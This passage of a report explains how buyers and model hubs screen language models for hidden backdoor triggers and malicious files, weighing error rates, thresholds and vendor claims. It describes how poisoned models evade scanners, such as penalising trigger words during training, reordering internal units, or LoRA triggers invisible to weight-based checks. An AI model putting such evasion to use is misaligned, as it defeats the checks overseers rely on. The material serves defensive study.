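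The next table uses the same two tests and the earlier costs of $20,000 for a false alarm and $2 million for a miss. It leaves out the cost of testing. In the rows with shared errors, the second test repeats 30% of the first test's false alarms.

| Rule | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Cost per model at 1 in 100 | Cost at 1 in 1,000 | Cost at 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First test alone | 88% | 2% | $2,796 | $640 | $424 |
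| Any flag | 98.8% | 3.8% | $985 | $776 | $755 |
| Any flag, shared errors | 98.8% | 3.2% | $874 | $663 | $642 |
| All flags | 79.2% | 0.04% | $4,167 | $423 | $49 |
| All flags, shared errors | 79.2% | 0.6% | $4,279 | $536 | $162 |

The any-flag rule is cheapest when 1 in 100 models is poisoned, and the all-flag rule is cheapest at the two lower base rates. At 1 in 10,000, accepting every model without a scan costs $200 per model, which is less than using the first test alone but more than using two independent tests. If the two tests share errors, they save almost nothing compared with not scanning.

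Both tests can also miss the same poisoned models, which weakens the any-flag rule. If the second test missed 50% of the poisoned models that the first missed, instead of 10%, the any-flag rule would detect 94% of all poisoned models instead of 98.8%.

Requiring every test to flag a model catches nothing if one test can't detect the kind of trigger involved. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* gave the same language model two kinds of page, one computed from the suspect model's weights and one comparing its output probabilities with those of its base model. Among 47 poisoned models with fully retrained layers, the language model flagged 40 from the weights and 46 from the outputs. Accepting a flag from either test would have caught all 47, and requiring both would have caught 39. Among 48 poisoned LoRA adapters, the language model flagged none from the weights and 41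 from the outputs, so requiring both would have caught none.

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compared methods that look for traces of hidden behaviour in a model's weights, internal activity or outputs. Penalising the hidden behaviour's words on ordinary prompts during training hid it from the methods based on activity and outputs, but not from those based on weights. Reordering the model's internal units hid it only from the weight-based methods. Either trick would get an attacker past an all-flag rule that required both kinds of evidence.

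Some organisations use a third test as a tiebreaker when the first two disagree. Kosack and colleagues report that this is still common in HIV testing, although the World Health Organization has never recommended it, because of the risk of false positives. The arithmetic for model screening supports the WHO's position. Suppose the first test flags a model, the second passes it, and an independent third test with the second's error rates flags it. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the chance that the model is poisoned is 18%, compared with 69% if the first two tests had both flagged it.

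### What different kinds of confirmation prove

The strongest confirmation of a hidden trigger is an input that reliably sets it off. If a scanner reconstructs a candidate trigger, the buyer can run 100 new prompts with and without it and compare the answers. If the model writes vulnerable code 90 times with the candidate and twice without it, the model has a trigger. The prompts should be new because the scanner chose the candidate from many, and one of them may have looked effective by chance on the original prompts. Trying the candidate on the base model also shows whether fine-tuning created the effect.

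Natural triggers can pass this test too, so it doesn't show who planted the trigger, or whether anyone did. The candidate may differ from the attacker's phrase, because training on one phrase may make similar phrases work. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* therefore calls its results "trigger-equivalent". In one case its method recovered only "ledger" from the trigger "Quartz ledger:", so a person had to guess and test the rest.

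A suspicious pattern in the weights is weaker evidence than a working trigger. In the same paper, the trigger still worked 97% of the time after all the weights the scanner had examined were restored to their original values, so the pattern was a by-product of the poisoning rather than what made the trigger work.

Comparing a model with its base shows what fine-tuning changed, but not whether the change is harmful. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained control models on the same prompts as their poisoned models, including the trigger, but with normal answers. One of their methods ranked the trigger first or second among all tokens in some poisoned models, which looked like a detection, but it ranked the trigger just as high in a control. The method had found a phrase that the model had learned to recognise, and a second test was still needed to check whether the phrase changed the model's behaviour.

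Provenance checks establish where a model came from, but many models have no digital signature, and a supplier may lie about the base model. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) tests such claims by giving two models the same random prompts and counting how often they choose the same next token. If a model agrees with its supposed parent significantly more often than with any of several unrelated models, it probably descends from that parent. On more than 600 models, the method had a precision of 90% to 95% and found 80% to 90% of the true relationships.

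Testing a model's ancestry is most useful when investigators have already confirmed a trigger in a parent model and want to find its descendants. It can't clear a flagged model, because a descendant of a trustworthy model may have gained a trigger during fine-tuning. Nikolić and colleagues assume the supplier isn't trying to disguise the model's origin.

Manual review can establish whether a change was authorised. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, the poisoned models wrote code that sent web requests to a different host when a trigger appeared. The reviewing language model flagged 40 of 47 poisoned models when its instructions prohibited changing hosts, but only 1 of 47 when they allowed that specific change. A human reviewer could similarly check a change against a contract or a supplier's written description. This check is only as reliable as the document, which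 a supplier who planted the trigger may have written.

### Alarms that nobody can confirm or clear

Many investigations will end with neither a working trigger nor an innocent explanation. Some scanners have a separate verdict for such cases. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes one that labels models "suspicious" when it finds anomalies but no clear harmful action. Clean models in its first test panel received this label, partly because rare and special tokens can behave differently from ordinary text. A buyer whose model is labeled "suspicious" still needs to estimate the chance of poisoning and compare it with the cut-off for the intended use.

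If 1 in 1,000 models is poisoned, a model that is flagged by the first test but passes an independent second test has about a 0.45% chance of being poisoned. That is more than four times the base rate but below the 1% cut-off in the earlier example, so the buyer should accept the model. It is just above the 0.4% cut-off for a buyer who wanted the model to run commands on company systems, so that buyer should reject it.

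If the second test can't run, or can't detect the kind of trigger the first test suggests, the chance stays at 4.2%. The buyer should then choose another model or limit this one to work where a trigger could do little damage, such as summarising text for a person to read.

A buyer who has to keep the model can monitor it in use. *Watch the Weights* (2025) describes a monitor that compares the suspect model's weights with those of its base model, finds the main directions in which fine-tuning changed them, and flags prompts that activate those directions unusually strongly. It reports flagging 93% to 100% of prompts containing a trigger and less than 1% of ordinary prompts, although *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* puts the same method's detection rate at 56% to 100%. The base-rate problem applies to prompts as well as models. At a false-positive rate of 1%, 10,000 ordinary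 prompts a day would produce 100 false alarms. That may be tolerable if the system declines to answer those prompts, but not if a person has to investigate each one.

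## How organisations set and use thresholds

A buyer who knows the base rate and how much harm errors would cause can calculate a threshold, but scanners usually come with a preset one, often based on statistical convention or the developer's own tests. Very few organisations seem to publish how they chose their thresholds.

### The 5% default in research tools

Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2022), in *MM-BD*, present a scanner for image classifiers that uses the conventional significance level of 0.05. For each class the model can recognise, such as "truck", the scanner searches for an input that makes the model favour that class over all others by the widest possible margin. A planted trigger tends to produce an unusually wide margin for the class the attacker wants. The scanner sets aside the largest margin $r_{\max}$, fits a distribution $H_0$ to the other margins and computes

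$$p = 1 - H_0(r_{\max})^{K-1}$$

where $K$ is the number of classes. It flags the model if $p$ is below 0.05. If the fitted distribution is accurate, the values of $p$ for clean models fall evenly between 0 and 1, so the scanner flags 5% of them. Three earlier detectors, NC, TABOR and PT-RED, use the same level.

The fit is often poor because there are few margins. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, has ten classes, which leaves nine margins for fitting the distribution. To get $p$ below 0.05, the largest margin must lie beyond the 99.4th percentile of that distribution. The rates measured on CIFAR-10 show the effect of fitting to so few margins.

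| Significance level | False-positive rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 11.3% | 91.3% |
| 0.02 | 11.3% | 88.0% |
| 0.01 | 6.7% | 85.3% |
| 0.005 | 0% | 82.3% |

The false-positive rate is more than twice what the theory predicts at a level of 0.05, and nearly seven times what it predicts at 0.01. The main test had only 30 clean CIFAR-10 models, so the 0% in the last row is compatible with a true rate of up to 9.5%.

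The 0.05 convention suits benchmarks, where researchers compare detectors at the same nominal strictness and a large share of the models are poisoned. If a detector catches 91.3% of poisoned models and wrongly flags exactly 5% of clean ones, about 95% of its alarms will be true when half the models are poisoned, but only 1.8% will be true in a repository where 1 in 1,000 is poisoned.

Wang and colleagues also found that unbalanced training data can cause false detections. They trained clean models on 1,000 images of each class except trucks, for which they used more. The scanner flagged the models when the surplus of trucks was severe, but not when it was moderate. In another test, it flagged 2 of 10 clean models that classify three-dimensional point clouds, possibly because such models have natural triggers.

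They also trained a clean model to have an abnormally large margin for one class. Its $p$ was about 0.00000000001, so it would have failed at any reasonable threshold. An honest developer would have no reason to train a model this way, but someone who wanted to fill a hub's review queue with false alarms could.

### What Hugging Face shows its users

Hugging Face runs several scanners and displays their results beside the files. These scanners look mainly for malicious code, so they reveal little about triggers in the weights, but they are the best-documented example of a hub acting on alarms. According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, an antivirus program checks every file each time someone uploads a change. A second scan lists the functions that a pickle file imports and highlights suspicious ones. The hub also shows results from the security companies Protect AI and JFrog. The file-scanning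 service VirusTotal (2025) describes a collaboration to connect its analysis to the hub.

If the antivirus program finds one unsafe file, Hugging Face warns visitors to the repository and advises the owner to remove the file. Users decide whether to download it. Hugging Face warns on its pickle scanning help page that the scan is "not 100% foolproof" and makes users responsible for checking safety, but it gives no error rate. It sometimes disables repositories that contain confirmed malware, as it did with the 13 that JFrog reported in November.

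Flagging a whole repository whenever any one of its files is flagged raises the false-positive rate. If a scanner wrongly flags 1% of clean files, a clean repository with ten such files has about a 10% chance of being flagged, assuming the errors are independent. Files in one repository often resemble each other, so the real figure is probably lower.

Qin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DITTO*, checked how the hub labels pickle files in recent repositories with more than 1,000 downloads a month. They found 9,544 such files:

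- Hugging Face labelled 5,840 "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe".
- The other 685, about 7%, had no valid scan result.

The researchers inspected all 21 "unsafe" files and all 685 unscanned ones by hand and found nothing malicious. Most of the 21 were versions of YOLO, a popular object detector, that call the common Python function getattr when they load. Attackers can also use getattr, so the scanners flag it without checking what it does in the file.

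Some buyers turn these labels into automatic rules. Cloudsmith's *Securing LLM dependencies against serialisation attacks* gives an example policy that rejects any Hugging Face model whose scan is incomplete or has a result other than "SAFE". Applied file by file to Qin and colleagues' sample, that policy would reject 3,704 of the 9,544 files, or 39%. At least 706 of these are harmless. The rule could still make sense for a company that can easily get the same weights in safetensors format, because it would lose little by rejecting a harmless pickle file.

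### Vendors' claims about false flags

The most widely quoted figure on Hugging Face's false alarms comes from JFrog (2025), which announced its partnership with the hub that March. JFrog analysed all the models the hub had marked "unsafe" because of pickle scanning and concluded that more than 96% were false positives. It also counted over 28,000 models marked "suspicious", including a legitimate one with 3 million downloads a month.

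According to the same announcement, JFrog's scanner "eliminates 96% of current false positives", which is a different claim. Suppose existing scanners flag 1,000 models, of which 960 are clean. A scanner that removed 96% of these false positives would clear about 922 models. If it kept every true alarm, 38 clean models and 40 malicious ones would still be flagged, so about half of the remaining alarms would be false.

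JFrog sells a competing scanner, so it benefits if existing ones look bad. But independent evidence supports its findings. Of the alarms that Ali and Case checked by hand, 98.6% were false. Qin and colleagues found no malicious files among the 21 marked "unsafe", though with so few files the true malicious share could be as high as about 13%. They are academics, but they were also presenting a new scanner.

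Vendors also have some freedom in deciding which alarms count as true. JFrog counts a model that opens the Windows calculator as a threat that other scanners failed to identify properly, because the same method could run a harmful command. *Hugging Face Unsafe Models*, from the security company Mend.io, lists several models that only open a web browser or print a message as "Confirmed Unsafe". If vendors counted only real attacks as true alarms, the share of false alarms would be even higher than they report.

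Vendors' volume figures also depend on whether they count issues or models. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* reports 352,000 issues in the 51,700 models it flagged, so a team that investigated each issue would have almost seven times as many cases as one that investigated each model.

A scanner can have a much lower false-positive rate and still raise mostly false alarms. Qin and colleagues' scanner traces what a pickle file would do and asks a language model whether that behaviour looks legitimate. In testing, it caught all 92 malicious files and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the 959 benign ones. ModelShield found that about 1 in 2,560 models on Hugging Face were malicious. At that rate, about 5% of the scanner's alarms would be true, compared with 0.6% for PickleScan at its earlier test rates.

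When Microsoft announced its scanner for hidden triggers, it claimed a "low false-positive rate" without giving a figure. It recommends using the scanner as one part of a broader defence.

### What official guidance asks of buyers

There seems to be no official limit on the error rates of model scanners, and no defence buyer appears to have published its threshold. Official guidance mostly recommends procedures.

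In the United States, NIST published *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), which provides a taxonomy of attacks on AI systems and ways to reduce the risk. NIST describes it as voluntary guidance. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, issued guidance on AI data with the NSA and the FBI. In it, the agencies tell organisations to verify third-party datasets and regularly audit how their AI systems behave, according to Digital Watch's *AI data risks prompt new global cybersecurity guidance*.

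CISA also backed later guidance on AI agents. The guidance covers third-party components and recommends deploying agents gradually, with close monitoring and human oversight (Security on Screen, *NSA joins the ASD's ACSC and others to release guidance*). The NSA, part of the US defence department, encourages defence organisations to apply it. Gradual deployment limits the harm from a trigger that screening missed, because a new agent has less access while its users are still learning how it behaves.

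The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) led guidance on AI supply chains, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and the NSA joined. It warns that a pre-trained model may already be compromised when an organisation acquires it. TechInformed reports that the guidance is meant to shape the questions and requirements that buyers put to vendors. Someone buying a scanner could usefully ask how many clean models the vendor tested it on, how many of those it flagged, and how varied the models' training was.

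TrojAI's final recommendations deal most directly with hidden triggers. Reese and colleagues advise organisations to have models tested before critical use, either by a dedicated "AI Red Team", which attacks a system to find its weaknesses, or by a certification body. They also recommend checking where data and models come from, filtering inputs and outputs while a model runs, and monitoring it for unusual behaviour. They give no error rate or threshold. The omission is understandable, because they also conclude that large language models make traditional detection methods obsolete and computationally infeasible, and a required error rate would be of little use if no scanner could meet it.

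### Why three screeners need different thresholds

The number of alarms depends on how many models an organisation screens. The next table compares a firm that acquires 50 models a year, a hub that receives 3,000 a day and a government agency that vets a single critical model. It uses the three settings of the invented scanner from the earlier cost comparison, with detection rates of 60%, 88% and 98%.

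| Screener | Strict (0.1% false positives) | Middle (2%) | Loose (8%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm, 50 models a year | 1 false alarm in 20 years | 1 a year | 4 a year |
| Hub, 3,000 models a day | 3 a day | 60 a day | 240 a day |
| Agency, 1 model | 0.1% chance of a false alarm | 2% chance | 8% chance |

Staff time hardly limits the firm's choice, so the firm can use the setting with the lowest expected cost. That is the middle setting, given the earlier costs of error and a base rate of 1 in 1,000.

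If 1 in 10,000 uploads is poisoned, the hub would find one poisoned model about every four days at the middle setting, along with roughly 230 false alarms. At the strict setting, it would find one about every six days, along with 17 false alarms. The strict setting makes much better use of a small team and exposes fewer innocent suppliers to suspicion. A first scan of the 3.27 million repositories already on Hugging Face would add about 65,000 false alarms at the middle setting, or 3,300 at the strict one.

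A hub could also use two thresholds. A model that scores above the lower one might get a note on its page, and a model that scores above the higher one might go to an analyst, who decides whether to remove it. The note is useful only if it is fairly rare. Hugging Face's "caution" label covers almost a third of the pickle files in Qin and colleagues' sample, so users may well learn to ignore that label.

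The agency has the strongest reason to choose the loose setting. It risks at most one false alarm, and it can spend weeks investigating if the model will run a critical system. Suppose it thinks there is a 1 in 100 chance that the supplier planted a trigger. A clean result lowers that to about 1 in 800 at the middle setting and about 1 in 4,600 at the loose setting, provided the scanner can detect the kind of trigger involved. The agency might investigate fully whatever the score, in which case it doesn't need a threshold.

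### What a usable policy records

A threshold is hard to defend or correct if nobody wrote down the assumptions behind it. The table shows what the firm might record if it used Microsoft's scanner to look for triggers that produce a fixed reply. The base rate, false-positive rate and procedures are illustrative, and the test results come from Bullwinkel and colleagues.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
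| Population | Downloaded language models with up to 14 billion parameters |
| True finding | Any trigger that could cause harm in the intended use |
| Base rate | 1 in 1,000, assumed; possibly as low as 1 in 100,000 |
| Detection rate | 88% (36 of 41 models; 95% interval 74% to 96%), measured on one trigger |
| False-positive rate | 2%, assumed; the test flagged 0 of 13 clean models, so up to 21% is possible |
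| Threshold | 0.5 on the similarity score |
| Investigation | A named analyst tests the candidate triggers within ten working days, and nobody uses the model until then |
| No verdict | Keep the model out of use until a suitable test gives a result |
| Review | Every year, after four alarms in 12 months, or when the scanner or the kind of model changes |

Error rates measured on one group of models don't transfer well to another. PickleScan flagged 6.3% of the benign files in the *PickleBall* set. Among files that Hugging Face had left without a result, it flagged 22.8% of those it could scan. Test labels can also be wrong. Qin and colleagues removed one file from *PickleBall*'s malicious set because it turned out to be harmless.

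Organisations need to record scans without a verdict separately so that nobody treats those files as clean. If a file on Hugging Face has no badge, its scan may be pending or may have failed. Sending such files to a second scanner helps only if that scanner can distinguish malicious files from benign ones. In *Beyond F1*, ModelScan returned no verdict on 48 malicious and 20 benign groups of files. ModelAudit flagged all 68, so its alarms did not help identify the malicious groups.

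Investigators need to decide which flagged models to review first and how to record unfinished cases. Mend.io selects flagged models partly by their number of downloads, runs its own scanner on them and then has a researcher read the code. It ignores alarms about one type of file that users don't normally load with the model. Until someone has reviewed a flagged model, its status is "Unconfirmed Unsafe", which is more informative than calling it safe or malicious.

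A hub also needs a clear way for suppliers to appeal. In *Unsafe classification and false-positive*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum, a user asks how to report a false alarm on a model from CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre. The person who replies doesn't know the procedure and points to a help page with an email address. If a security organisation has trouble finding the right contact, an individual developer probably will too.

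When the firm reviews its threshold, it can check the assumed false-positive rate against the alarms it has had. If the rate is really 2%, the chance of four or more false alarms from 50 models is less than 2%. If it is 10%, the chance is about 75%. Four alarms in a year would be a good reason to doubt the assumed rate, unless the investigations had found real triggers.

When poisoned models are rare, a hub can estimate its scanner's false-positive rate from one day's flags, without first collecting thousands of models known to be clean. If the scanner flags 60 of 3,000 models, the rate is about 2%, give or take half a percentage point. The hub can then adjust the threshold to match its analysts' capacity. The daily count doesn't show how many poisoned models the scanner misses. To measure that, the hub would have to regularly scan models it has poisoned itself, using new kinds of trigger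 as researchers discover them.
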